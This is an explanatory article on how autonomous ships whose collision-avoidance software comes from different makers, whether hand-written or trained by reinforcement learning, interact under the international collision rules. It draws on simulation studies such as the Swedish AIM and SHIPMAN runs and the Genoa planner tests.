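# Coordinating autonomous ships that have been trained differently and must share the sea safely

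## Autonomous ships, collision rules and the coordination problem

An autonomous ship has software that can choose a course and speed, and carry out the choice, without a person stepping in. Many companies now build such software, and each tests its own, mostly by simulating encounters with other ships and counting collisions, close passes and breaches of the traffic rules. Two ships with no failures in these tests can still collide with each other, because the right manoeuvre depends on what the other ship is about to do, and each company tests only against its own assumptions about how other ships behave.

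Ships trying to avoid each other face what game theorists call a coordination problem. Two people who meet in a corridor pass safely if both step to their right or both step to their left. They bump if one steps right and the other left, although neither step is a mistake on its own. Timing makes the problem harder for ships, because a large ship can take minutes to slow down or turn, and from a few miles away it is hard to tell whether it has started.

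Seafarers coordinate by following the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs. These rules determine which way a ship should turn and which of two ships should give way, but they leave a good deal to the judgement of trained officers on the spot. Programmers of autonomous ships have to make those decisions in advance, and nothing requires two companies to make them the same way.

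### What sails today

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, for a ship that can operate to some degree without human interaction. Many such ships still carry a crew. An uncrewed surface vessel, or USV, is usually a small boat that either runs on its own or is steered remotely. USVs are the more active market so far. MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore*, an August 2026 article on the market, counts 825 designs and prototypes from more than 300 suppliers, though that figure includes large ships and underwater craft. USVs already survey seabeds and inspect wind farms and cables. One of them, Reach Remote 1, was hired in February 2026 to inspect about 3,500 kilometres of subsea pipeline in Norway and along the export routes to Denmark, Germany and Britain.

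There are still few large ships without crews, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The best-documented group is Japanese. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Japan's transport ministry approved four ships for autonomous navigation, according to *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) by the Nippon Foundation, the charity that funds the project. They are the ferry Olympia Dream Seto, the container ships Genbu and Mikage, and Hokuren Maru No. 2, a cargo ship that lorries drive onto. Genbu is 135 metres long and Hokuren Maru No. 2 is 174, according to the Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026). A different group of companies led the work on each ship, and the routes of Genbu and Mikage both run between Kobe and Nagoya, so ships from different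 developers already share a coast. The word "autonomous" may overstate how these ships currently operate, since JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reports that the ferry's operator plans to use the autonomous functions fully only once its crew knows them better.

Some ordinary crewed merchant ships also have software that can take over collision avoidance. The Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai (2026) reports more than 500 orders for HiNAS Control, which detects nearby vessels and manoeuvres around them. DNV, a classification society (a body that sets technical standards for ships and certifies that they meet them), has approved it for many types of ship. For years to come, most vessels that these ships meet will have a human officer on the bridge and no such software.

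### The rules for two ships

The convention of turning right is older than the COLREGs. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (Porathe, 2019) recounts that in 1840 Trinity House in London drew up rules for steamers, including one that those on crossing courses should turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. Today's regulations have 41 rules, according to the IMO's *COLREG*, and bind every vessel on the high seas and the waters connected with them. Autonomous ships are not exempt. The MASS Code, the IMO's new and so far voluntary code for such ships, requires them to comply, as *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) notes.

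NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), an American government printing, contains the full text of the collision rules. The rules distinguish three encounters between two engine-driven ships that are in sight of each other and at risk of colliding. In a head-on meeting, where the courses are opposite or nearly so, both ships turn to starboard. In a crossing, the ship that has the other on its own starboard side must keep out of the way and should avoid passing ahead. In overtaking, the ship coming up from behind keeps clear until it is well past. "Behind", one of the few terms the rules define exactly, means more than 22.5 degrees aft of the other ship's beam, the line straight out from its side.

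Crossing and overtaking therefore give the two vessels different roles. Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to keep clear by taking "early and substantial action". The stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed, even when there is a risk of collision, so that the give-way vessel can predict its path and steer around it.

Rule 17 relaxes the stand-on vessel's duty to keep its course and speed in stages. The vessel may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking proper action. It must act once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. If it chooses to act before then in a crossing, it should not turn to port for a ship on its own port side. The 2019 paper *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs* explains that the give-way vessel may turn to starboard at the same moment, which would send both ships into the same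 water.

Two more rules matter for software. Rule 8 requires any turn or change of speed made to avoid a collision to be large enough for the other ship to notice, by eye or on radar, and says that a series of small changes should be avoided. Rule 2 holds crews responsible for neglecting the ordinary practice of seamen, and allows a ship to depart from the other rules when immediate danger makes it necessary, so software must also be able to detect when that exception applies.

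### Rules without numbers

The design researcher Thomas Porathe, in *Safety of autonomous shipping* (2019), read the collision rules from a programmer's point of view and found that they do not define "early" in miles or minutes, or "substantial" as a size of turn. They also give no figure for when a stand-on vessel may act. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) makes the same criticism of "safe distance", and *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) makes it of the 41 rules in general. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, advises passing no closer than 2 nautical miles in the open sea and 1 in restricted waters, but this is guidance, and passing closer does not in itself break the law.

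Custom settles some of what the rules leave open, and sometimes overrides the roles they assign. An officer of a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn told Porathe that the ship kept out of everybody's way because it was so fast and manoeuvrable. The ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør mostly do the same. A program that applied the crossing rule strictly would predict that such a ferry would stand on, and on most days that prediction would be wrong.

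Porathe argues against writing numbers into the COLREGs, because the text would grow enormous and still miss cases, and because open wording lets courts and seafarers adjust as ships change. Porathe would rather have the makers choose the numbers, for instance by studying records of real traffic in each area to see when ships there turn. This seems right as an argument about the legal text, but it does not help two makers agree, since each can study good data, choose careful values, and end up with a different meaning of "early".

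### One crossing, two settings

Most of the 48 collision-avoidance methods that Burmeister and Constapel (2021), in *Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Sea*, reviewed start from the closest point of approach, or CPA: the distance at which two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed. The time until they reach that point is the TCPA. When both values fall below some threshold, the software steps in. If r is the position of ship B as seen from ship A, and v is B's velocity minus A's, then

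TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²  and  CPA = |r + v × TCPA|.

Suppose ship A is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Ship B is 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of A, about 5.7 nautical miles away, and is heading west at 12 knots. B's position relative to A is r = (4, 4) and its relative velocity is v = (−12, −12), so r · v is −96 and |v|² is 288. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is therefore a third of an hour, or 20 minutes. The distance at that point (CPA) is zero, so the ships will collide if neither changes course or speed. B's compass bearing from A stays fixed at 45 degrees, which Rule 7 treats as a sign of collision risk. B is on A's starboard side, so A must give way and B must stand on.

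Suppose ship A must give way and ship B should hold its course. A's maker has set its software to act when the time to the closest point of approach falls to 6 minutes. B's maker has set B to use its Rule 17 permission to manoeuvre at 12 minutes, reasoning that a give-way vessel that has done nothing by then probably won't. No rule forbids either setting. A will do well against ships that wait until 5 minutes, and B will do well against ships that give way at 15. But when A and B meet, B manoeuvres first, at a distance of 3.4 miles, while A is still holding its course.

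Suppose B then halves its speed to 6 knots, which the rules allow. Taken alone, this works, because A would now cross ahead of B and CPA would open from zero to 1.07 miles. It also raises TCPA from 12 minutes to 14.4, so A's software waits longer still. But if A's maker adopted the 2-mile guideline, 1.07 miles is too close, and at 6 minutes A turns to starboard to pass behind B, as a give-way vessel should. A 60-degree turn at 6 minutes would have cleared B by 0.85 miles if B had kept its speed, but with B at half speed it brings the ships within 0.14 miles of each other, or about 260 metres, which is less than two lengths of Genbu.

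These calculations are crude. They treat turns and changes of speed as instantaneous, and they ignore that a decent program would recalculate with B's new speed and reject that turn. But A's software would still need an assumption about whether B will stay slow, speed up again or turn, and if B's software is recalculating too, B's next move depends on A's.

Existing software is also weakest on the stand-on side of this encounter. Burmeister and Constapel found that most algorithms cover the period before any risk arises and the ordinary give-way duty. These algorithms leave out the late moments when a stand-on vessel may or must act, because acting then requires much better knowledge of how the ship handles.

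### What one ship knows about another

A's software cannot look up B's 12-minute setting. It has radar and AIS, the automatic identification system, which broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. Large ships must carry AIS, and most of the methods in Burmeister and Constapel's survey that name their sensors rely on AIS and radar. AIS gives a good account of what a ship is doing now, but not of when its software will act or what role the software has assigned to its own ship. Porathe proposed adding at least a letter "A" to the AIS symbol of a ship in autonomous mode, so that others could identify it as autonomous. The survey also found that few methods considered a target's rate of turn, and a program that ignores it will detect a turn later than it could. From 2028 ships may carry a successor to AIS, the VHF data exchange system, which IMO expects to carry more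 data and make false positions harder to broadcast.

Human crews misjudge each other's intentions too. In 1972 the ferry St. Germain, out of Dunkirk, was turning slowly to port in the English Channel to run south-west outside the traffic lanes. The pilot of the bulk carrier Adarte recognised the radar echo as the Dover ferry and assumed that it would cross ahead as usual. That would have made Adarte the give-way vessel, so the pilot turned to starboard, but in small steps that nobody on the ferry noticed. The ferry kept turning, the ships collided, and several passengers died. Porathe rightly retells the case as one of misread intentions, and it also shows that a pilot can misread a situation and then apply the correct rule for the situation they think they are in.

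Much of this uncertainty goes away when both ships run the same software. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) describes ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two vessels with the same planner, with no collisions or rule violations. In a head-on encounter, each vessel planned to do half of the avoiding and predicted that the other would do the other half. Both predictions were correct because both vessels were making the same calculation. This is encouraging for a fleet from one maker, but it is weak evidence about encounters with another maker's ship, which may plan to do all of the avoiding or none. In simulations with mixed traffic, *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) traced collisions to encounters in which the other vessel did not react according to the rules.

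### More than two ships

Like the discussion so far, the COLREGs deal with pairs of ships. Lercher and colleagues describe a ship that is being overtaken by one vessel while another crosses from its starboard side. It must hold its course and speed for the overtaking vessel but turn to starboard for the crossing one. Rule 2 puts avoiding a collision above everything else, but the COLREGs have no rule for which of the two duties takes priority when the ship cannot meet both.

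Many existing programs handle the duty to give way first. A program could just as reasonably put the least manoeuvrable vessel first, by extending the list in Rule 18 that ranks fishing and sailing vessels above engine-driven ones, or start with whichever conflict its sensors detect first, as one simulation of reacting ships does. All three are compatible with current law. But an overtaking vessel may pass on either side, and if it has chosen the starboard side expecting the ship ahead to hold its course, a turn to starboard by that ship puts it across the overtaking vessel's bow.

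In dense traffic, giving way to one ship can create a close encounter with another, which can lead to more in turn. Porathe gives the example of the waters off Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark. Authorities have long reduced the choices ships face in such places by establishing one-way lanes. IMO cites a 1981 study that counted 60 collisions in the Strait of Dover between 1956 and 1960, and only 16 in a comparable period twenty years later, after the lanes were introduced. Research software has been slower to address these conditions. In Burmeister and Constapel's survey, only one method specifically covered sailing in such lanes, 14 papers tested nothing beyond a single encounter, and two tested with more than ten vessels.

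### How the software comes to differ

Engineers build collision-avoidance systems in two broad ways. One is to write the controller by hand, specifying the steps it follows. A common form is model predictive control, in which the program simulates possible manoeuvres a short way into the future, scores each for safety, rule-following and delay, starts the best one, and repeats the process moments later. The system in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* has several layers, one of which strictly enforces the encounter rules.

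A learned controller gets its behaviour from practice. In reinforcement learning, the program steers a simulated ship through many encounters and receives a numerical reward, which is higher for progress towards the destination and lower for collisions or breaches of the rules. Training then adjusts the program to raise the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the ship observes into an action and is usually held in a neural network. Reinforcement learning was rare but growing in the work that Burmeister and Constapel covered. By November 2026, *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) could describe a line of such work, but it still listed translating the COLREGs into algorithms as an unsolved difficulty. Learned controllers still need the missing numbers, because someone has to write the reward. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement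 learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), the ship must make its give-way manoeuvre within a set time and clear the risk within twice that time, and the research team had to choose the time. That paper and the 2022 one on recurrent learning both concentrate on the give-way role, so neither helps much in deciding how long B should wait.

Ships with different collision-avoidance systems, or heterogeneous ships, can differ in four ways, which call for different remedies.

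The most familiar differences between ships are in their sensors and handling. In fog, Rule 19 replaces the usual roles, and neither ship is required to keep its course and speed. As Porathe notes, fog comes in banks, so a ship in clear air may be approaching one that is hidden. Software that measures visibility only around its own ship will then apply the wrong rule. Only three of the methods in the 2021 survey took visibility into account. Lercher and colleagues use two standard ship models, one 175 metres long and the other 305, whose limits on acceleration differ by a factor of 19. At those limits, the shorter ship slows by 6 knots in 13 seconds and the longer one in about 4 minutes. From a distance, the longer ship could look as if it is ignoring its duty even when it is slowing as fast as it can.

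Ships with identical hulls can still differ in how their software interprets the rules and in its settings. *Staying on Spec* (2026) counts an encounter as head-on when the other vessel approaches within 10 degrees of the bow. If another maker chose 15 degrees, its software would have both ships turn in some encounters where the first maker's would have one of them hold its course. Both would at least turn to starboard, so this mismatch is milder than the one over timing. Under Rule 14, an officer in doubt must assume the meeting is head-on, but a program with a sharp boundary classifies every encounter one way or the other, so it never applies that instruction. One advantage of settings is that makers can publish and compare them. Swedish researchers have simulated ships with identical and with different software to see how much such choices matter.

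Training is harder to inspect. Two policies can have the same sensors, reward and interpretation of the COLREGs and still behave differently because they were trained among different ships. If the simulated traffic always gave way early, a policy may come to rely on that, and an inspector could not trace this reliance to any line of code.

Adaptation in service means that a ship's behaviour changes after its tests, through an update from the maker or through learning on board. Porathe thought "lifelong" learning would probably help, because the system would gain experience much as a junior officer does. But Porathe doubted the IMO would accept a system on the bridge that was not certified to behave in a predetermined way.

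## Simulated encounters between ships running different and identical software

The settings of ships A and B in the earlier crossing were made up, but a Swedish team has simulated similar encounters with real software. *COLREG 2* by Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) comes from Chalmers University of Technology and the research institute RISE, and is part of a government research programme run by the organisation Lighthouse. The team ran two collision-avoidance programs on simulated ships, first in pairs and then in threes, and varied the settings.

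### Two programs and when they act

The first program was AIM (Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring), which the marine technology company Wärtsilä was developing to advise officers on crewed ships. AIM proposes a new route or speed, and the officer decides whether to accept it. For the experiment, the team turned on automatic acceptance, so each ship carried out AIM's top suggestion.

Wärtsilä has not published the algorithm, but two settings control when it intervenes. One is the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA), which the team set to 12 or 18 minutes in the three-ship scenarios. The other is the safety domain, the area that the software is meant to keep free of other ships. AIM's domain is a lopsided oval. On a 169-metre container ship, the default reaches 0.37 nautical miles ahead, 0.27 to starboard, 0.18 to port and 0.09 astern. The team also tried a larger domain, which reaches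 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 nautical miles in the same directions.

The second program, SHIPMAN, came from the developer SEAMADE and is much simpler. It begins a fixed manoeuvre at a set distance from the other ship, 40 ship lengths when the two meet head-on and 30 when they cross or one overtakes the other. In a crossing, for example, the give-way ship steers for a point five lengths behind the other ship. A stand-on ship with SHIPMAN keeps its course and speed.

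Both triggers are reasonable, but they can be minutes apart. Suppose two 169-metre ships meet head-on at 15 knots each, one with AIM set to 12 minutes and the other with SHIPMAN. They close at 30 knots, or half a mile a minute, so the AIM ship acts when they are 6 miles apart. The SHIPMAN ship acts at forty ship lengths, which is 6,760 metres, or 3.65 miles. That is 7.3 minutes before the two would meet and 4.7 minutes after the AIM ship acts.

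In open water this delay is probably harmless, because both ships turn to starboard in the end. The trouble is how little the SHIPMAN ship can observe in the meantime. If two ships of equal speed are D miles apart and exactly head-on, and one of them turns by an angle θ, they will pass at a distance of

CPA = D × sin(θ/2).

At 6 miles, a turn of 3.4 degrees is enough to pass the other ship at 0.18 miles, the edge of AIM's default domain on the port side. An officer on the other ship could easily miss a turn that small, and under Rule 8 a turn should be easy to notice. With the larger domain, the turn grows to 9.6 degrees. So a ship with an early trigger and a small domain may already have turned without the other ship noticing.

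The order of the two triggers can also reverse. When a 169-metre ship at 20 knots is overtaking another at 14.5 knots, they close at only 5.5 knots. An AIM ship, with its 12-minute trigger, would act at 1.1 miles. A SHIPMAN ship, with its trigger of 30 ship lengths, would act at 2.74 miles, about 30 minutes before the ships would meet and 18 minutes before the AIM ship. Which program acts first depends on how fast the ships are closing, so nobody could learn to expect one to be early and the other late.

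### How encounters between two ships went wrong

Most of the detailed findings come from encounters in which both ships ran AIM. Head-on meetings in open water all ended safely, whatever the domain settings. Crossings and overtakings, in which the two ships have unequal roles, went less well.

For one give-way ship near the Danish island of Anholt, the team compared AIM's suggestions with the timing set to 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes. The suggestions were different types of manoeuvre, rather than larger versions of the same one for later starts, although a nearby navigation mark probably influenced them too. An observer who knew that a ship ran AIM, but not how its operator had set it, would still have struggled to predict what it would do.

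The safety domain caused a different problem. In one set of crossings, a container ship at 20 knots had to give way to a chemical tanker at 14.5 knots. When the two had domains of about the same size, the container ship turned and the tanker held its course, as it should. When the team gave the tanker a domain twice as large, reaching 2 miles ahead, the tanker changed course as well. The container ship had turned enough to meet its own settings but was still coming too close under the tanker's settings.

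In another crossing, the container ship was due to pass half a mile ahead of the tanker. This was close to the limit of the container ship's small domain, and AIM's assessment of the tanker switched between dangerous and safe. Eventually the container ship turned to starboard. Its predicted path now ran through the tanker's larger domain, so the tanker also made a marked turn to starboard. This gave the container ship room to turn back to port and follow the tanker round, keeping the tanker just outside its own domain.

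A domain measures only the space around a program's own ship, and Weber and colleagues doubt that one domain can serve both the stand-on and give-way roles. A stand-on vessel that reacts to every intrusion into its domain will often act before Rule 17 allows it to. On the give-way side, AIM turns only far enough to keep the other ship outside the domain. Mariners usually point the bow behind the stand-on vessel first, then come back gradually. The larger turn adds a little time, but the other crew can see it, even at night, because it brings a different sidelight into view.

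Overtaking produced the clearest conflict between ships with the same preferences. The overtaken ship should hold its course and speed, but in these simulations it never did. With default settings on both ships, the faster ship tended to pass on the starboard side of the slower one, probably because its domain needs less room to port. The slower ship had the same kind of domain and also had reason to keep other traffic on its port side, so it turned to starboard, towards the overtaking ship. The shared preference helps in a head-on meeting, where each ship leaves the other to port, but identical software does not guarantee coordination when two ships have to do different things.

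Shallow water complicated even the head-on case. With a shoal to the east, AIM turned a north-east-bound ship to port, against Rule 14, to stay in deep water. Under other settings it turned to starboard, but only by shrinking its own domain, and in a run with a stationary fishing boat in the way it passed about 260 metres from the shallows. A human officer on the oncoming ship might have noticed the shoal on the chart and made a wide turn early so the other ship could keep its course.

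### Planned routes and missing memory

Most research on collision avoidance assumes straight tracks, but real ships follow routes with turns. Weber and colleagues looked at a stand-on vessel approaching a planned turn to port. AIM turned it to port in the middle of the encounter, while labelling the manoeuvre as last-moment and contrary to the COLREGs. The team could not establish why, but suspected that the planned route had influenced the manoeuvre. A planned change of speed could cause a similar problem, since a stand-on vessel must hold its speed as well as its course.

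In that crossing, one odd manoeuvre then led to another. After each manoeuvre, AIM replaces the planned route with the new one and keeps no record of the encounter that prompted the change. The give-way vessel still detected a risk of collision, so it slowed down to let the other ship pass ahead, which removed the danger. But the stand-on vessel's software then checked its own new route against the slower ship and detected what looked like a new threat. It planned another detour, starting with a turn to port, and the give-way vessel had to react. The ships eventually passed at a safe distance. When the team reran the crossing with other domain settings, the ships took widely different tracks.

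A second case, with three ships, was more dangerous. One ship had turned to port and another to starboard, and both were following their new routes. The first ship's software predicted that the second ship would continue in a straight line. It therefore detected a crossing in which the first ship had to give way, and planned to pass behind the second. The second ship's software detected no encounter, because its own route included a turn to port that would keep it clear of the other ships. The second ship made that turn at about the moment the first was turning to pass behind it.

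Both programs recalculated while the ships moved, and the team saw a risk that the calculations would loop without reaching a solution. The problem arose because one ship's program had information about the bend in its route and the other ship's program had no way to get it.

Some of the false alarms came from the way ships turn. After a large change of course, a ship swings past its new heading before it settles, and other software can mistake the swing for a new course. Weber and colleagues suggest that an autonomous ship should perhaps wait while another ship is turning faster than a set rate. This rule would be easy to put into a common standard, but the rate would have to be chosen carefully, because waiting uses up time in which the ship could be getting out of the way.

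### Three ships and mixed software

The team then used three scenarios, each with the 169-metre container ship and two tankers, 183 and 144 metres long. At Anholt, the larger tanker had to give way to the container ship, which had to give way to the smaller tanker and had little room to starboard. At Fehmarn, in the Baltic, the container ship was overtaking the larger tanker while both had to give way to the smaller one, with a closed military area to starboard. Off Halland, on Sweden's west coast, the container ship was overtaking the smaller tanker while the larger one approached from ahead, and all three had land to the east.

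The team ran AIM on all three ships and varied the domains and the setting for time to closest point of approach (TCPA). Some combinations produced tidy tracks and others erratic ones.

AIM and SHIPMAN met only in the Halland scenario. The team tried all six ways of dividing the three ships between the two programs, with SHIPMAN on one ship in three of them and on two ships in the other three. It ran all six with the default domain and again with the larger one, keeping AIM at 12 minutes. With the default domain, the tracks were orderly and fairly similar to those of human crews, even though every run mixed software from two developers. Weber and colleagues do not describe the runs with the larger domain this way.

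At Halland, mixing two developers' programs did not by itself cause disorder, and a setting that an operator can change may have mattered more than which program a ship ran. One possible reason is that SHIPMAN holds its course whenever it is the stand-on vessel, which makes AIM's straight-line predictions more likely to be right. A small domain also gives AIM fewer reasons to react. The study did not test either explanation, but both suggest that a standard for autonomous ships should cover settings as well as algorithms.

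The study is much better evidence of how such failures arise than of how often they occur. The team judged the three-ship tracks by eye and published no collision counts or passing distances for them. It made few runs and notes that small changes in starting positions or speeds can lead to very different outcomes. The simulations had calm water, good visibility, no current and almost no errors in the position data, which probably made the software look better than it is. On the other hand, AIM was unfinished and was doing a job that Wärtsilä did not intend for it. An officer using it as an adviser would presumably have rejected the turn to port that AIM itself had labelled as against the rules.

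### The same scenarios with people on the bridge

Human navigators had already sailed these scenarios. Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, put 19 Swedish participants on three linked simulator bridges, who completed 10 runs without AIM and 11 with its suggestions on a screen. The 2023 team found that the human tracks were orderly in all three scenarios, in sharp contrast to many of the tracks AIM produced.

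Before each run, the navigators wrote down how they expected the other two ships to manoeuvre, and 42 of the 109 predictions (38.5%) were wrong. They rarely used the radio to ask about the others' intentions, yet no wrong prediction led to an unsafe situation. In 51 of 58 cases the navigators kept to their original plan, and in 18 of those they adjusted it somewhat along the way.

Good prediction therefore cannot fully explain the tidy tracks. AIM also adjusts constantly, but its adjustments sometimes trigger further ones. One likely difference is that a navigator still remembers the encounter and the plan after the first manoeuvre, and so makes a small correction, while AIM starts from scratch. Weber and colleagues do not settle whether people share an understanding of the rules or are just more adaptable.

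In the 2022 runs of the Halland scenario, for example, AIM had identical settings on every bridge, yet it first suggested that the container ship turn to port and that the tanker approaching it head-on turn to starboard. Both turns would have taken the ships to the same side, away from the land. The ships were 12 miles apart, so they had plenty of time, but following both suggestions could have turned a head-on meeting into a crossing.

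Most of the human crews moved in the same directions. The container ship passed the slower tanker on its port side, and its crew relied on the oncoming ship's crew to see that the other two ships had land beside them and to turn far enough to leave room for both. This worked, although Weber and colleagues note that it could count as a breach of the COLREGs. AIM calculates each turn as if the other ships will hold their courses, so nothing in its calculation would make it leave that extra room.

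The comparison probably makes people look somewhat better than they are. The participants had about ten minutes to study the traffic before each run. They were also all Swedish men with similar training, and seven of the 19 were final-year students at a maritime academy or university. In a sense, the trials therefore also tested similar participants against each other, and crews from different countries and fleets might have produced messier tracks. Neither study put people and autonomous ships in the same encounter. The 2022 project had planned to, but dropped this to save simulator time for the human trials.

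One indirect clue to how such an encounter might go is that the participants' expectations of another ship matched the type of manoeuvre AIM first suggested for it in only 56 of 110 cases. They did slightly better at predicting human crews, although the two measures are not quite the same.

### The same planner on both ships

In *Interaction between COLREG-compliant collision avoidance systems in a multiple MASS scenario*, Zaccone and Martelli (2023) of the University of Genoa tested whether mismatched settings are the only problem by simulating two ships with the same software and settings. Their planner searches for a track that follows the collision rules, stays at least 0.5 miles from every other ship and needs as little steering as possible. In earlier work it had handled simulated ships that did not react to it. This time both ships ran the planner, without communicating. Every 60 seconds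 each made a new plan, assuming the other would keep its present course and speed.

Zaccone and Martelli ran each of six scenarios 2,000 times with random starting points and destinations. The ships sailed at 10 knots, except in overtaking encounters, where the slower ship sailed at 5 knots. They counted a run as a success if the ships stayed at least 0.5 miles apart.

| Encounter | Successful runs | Closest pass in any run (nautical miles) | Replans that found no route |
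|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, open water | 91.7% | 0.48 | 0.5% |
| Crossing around a buoy | 98.8% | 0.06 | 1.2% |
| Head-on, open water | 94.2% | 0.47 | 0.7% |
| Head-on, channel | 94.8% | 0.47 | 0.8% |
| Overtaking, open water | 95.0% | 0.04 | 9.2% |
| Overtaking, channel | 94.9% | 0.01 | 10.2% |

The success rates are a poor guide to the danger. Open-water crossings failed most often, about 166 times in 2,000, but the worst of them missed the limit by only 0.02 miles (about 37 metres). Overtaking failed less often but far more seriously. The closest pass was 0.01 miles (about 19 metres), which is a collision between large ships, although the text of the paper gives it as 0.02 miles, which is hardly better. Crossings around a buoy had the best success rate, but in at least one of them the ships came within about 110 metres of each other.

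Two ships can come too close even when neither planner makes an error in its own terms. Suppose the faster ship plans to pass the slower one at just over half a mile, which leaves little to spare, because its planner selects the track with the least steering. At the same moment, the slower ship's planner projects the faster ship's present course in a straight line, calculates that it will come too close, and plans a turn. For the next 60 seconds, both ships carry out plans that assume the other will hold its course. The faster ship covers about 310 metres in that time and the slower one about 155. If they have turned towards the same side, much of the gap that both plans relied on is gone.

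A minute later, each planner detects the other ship's new heading and treats it as permanent. Both planners may then reverse their decisions at the same time. Once the ships are less than half a mile apart, any new track would violate the half-mile limit from the start. When the planner finds no route, the ship continues on its old one, which rests on a prediction that has already proved wrong. This would explain why unsuccessful replans were about ten times as common in overtaking as in most other encounters.

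Overtaking also lasts longer than a head-on meeting. At a relative speed of 5 knots, the faster ship needs 12 minutes to gain a mile on the slower one, which leaves time for 12 rounds of replanning. Two ships that meet head-on at 10 knots each close a mile in 3 minutes. The planner's published constraints also do not require an overtaken ship to hold its course, so, as with AIM, a ship that was supposed to be predictable was free to move.

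Zaccone and Martelli deliberately chose a tight limit to stress the planner, and they propose a larger safety distance for overtaking. This would turn many of the near-collisions into ordinary close passes, but it would not correct the wrong prediction. A real ship would also need some of the extra distance to allow for sensor errors and delays, which the simulation left out.

### What newer experiments add

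Unlike the Genoa study, *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, from October 2026, tests what happens if vessels drop the assumption that others hold their course. It simulates small boats on Amsterdam canals. One version of its planner keeps that assumption, so each boat predicts that the others will maintain their course and speed. In 100 head-on meetings between two boats using this version, there were 6 collisions and 2 deadlocks, and in a quarter of the runs both boats dodged to the left, against the rules. With four boats, 18 of 60 runs ended in a collision or a deadlock.

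The other versions, which use the joint planning described earlier, had no collisions or deadlocks in 780 runs. Since most of the planner stayed the same, this is good evidence that the straight-line prediction causes many of the failures. Replanning more often apparently doesn't solve the problem, because boats with the straight-line prediction still collided even though they update their plans in steps of a tenth of a second.

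But joint planning assumes that every boat optimises the same objective, which was true here because all the boats ran the same planner. These runs, like the encounters described earlier, are therefore weak evidence about meetings with another maker's boats.

*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) discusses a family of methods that limit a vehicle's controls so that it cannot enter an unsafe state. Early work on groups of vehicles also typically assumed that all of them followed the specified control law and cooperated. Later methods were designed for neighbours that actively try to cause a collision. This assumption is safer but pessimistic, and a ship that applied it to every neighbour could find very few acceptable routes in a busy strait.

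Other recent studies simulate different kinds of ship together, but not software from different developers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A negotiation method for cooperative collision avoidance between ships*, start from the same problem as the Swedish team. They simulate one autonomous ship meeting one conventional ship, whose crew they represent with a formula for its preferences. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* covers 4,049 critical traffic scenarios with vessels of several types, but its simulated vessels all use the same model of how to follow the rules. The most direct published test of hand-written software from separate developers still appears to be the 2023 Halland runs, in which one product was unfinished and another could handle only the basic encounters.

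## Ships trained by reinforcement learning that meet unfamiliar ships

In the Halland runs, the researchers could look up the two programs' settings, which were 12 minutes for one and 30 or 40 ship lengths for the other. A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such setting. It learns when to turn, and how far, from long practice in a simulator, so its behaviour depends partly on which other ships it practised with.

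### How a policy is trained

Training takes millions of steps. At each step, the simulator gives the policy a list of numbers describing the situation, the policy returns an action, the simulator moves all the ships, and a formula calculates the reward.

In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, the policy's input is a list of eleven numbers that give the ship's own speed and rate of turn; the other ship's distance, direction, speed and relative heading; and the distance and direction of the destination. Every 15 seconds the policy chooses how hard to accelerate and how quickly to change the rate of turn. A run lasts at most 80 steps, or 20 minutes.

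What a ship can observe limits how early it can act. *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of the Singapore Strait, lets a policy observe the ten nearest vessels within 1 nautical mile. Two ships approaching head-on at 10 knots each close that distance in three minutes, so this policy could never learn to give way 12 minutes before they would meet.

The reward has to combine arriving, keeping a safe distance and following the rules, and two makers who reward these same things but weight them differently could end up with ships that accept very different risks. Lin, Zhang and Yuen (2026), in *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports*, end each run with +1 for arriving, −1 for a collision or for leaving navigable water, and −0.6 for running out of time. Suppose that going through a gap in the traffic leads to a collision with probability p and otherwise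 to arrival. Counting only these final scores, going through earns 1 − 2p on average, which is better than waiting until time runs out if p is below 0.8. If the collision penalty were 10 instead of 1, that limit would fall to about 0.15. The full reward also has smaller terms at every step, for progress, heading, rule-following and closeness to other ships, which shift these limits.

Rule-following is hard to reward because the simulator can only judge it afterwards. In the falsification study, an encounter counts once it has lasted 60 seconds. A ship that must give way to a crossing vessel then has 75 seconds to turn by at least 20 degrees and 150 seconds to remove the risk of collision, so the simulator's judgement can come three and a half minutes after the encounter began. These values come from earlier work based on knowledge of the open sea.

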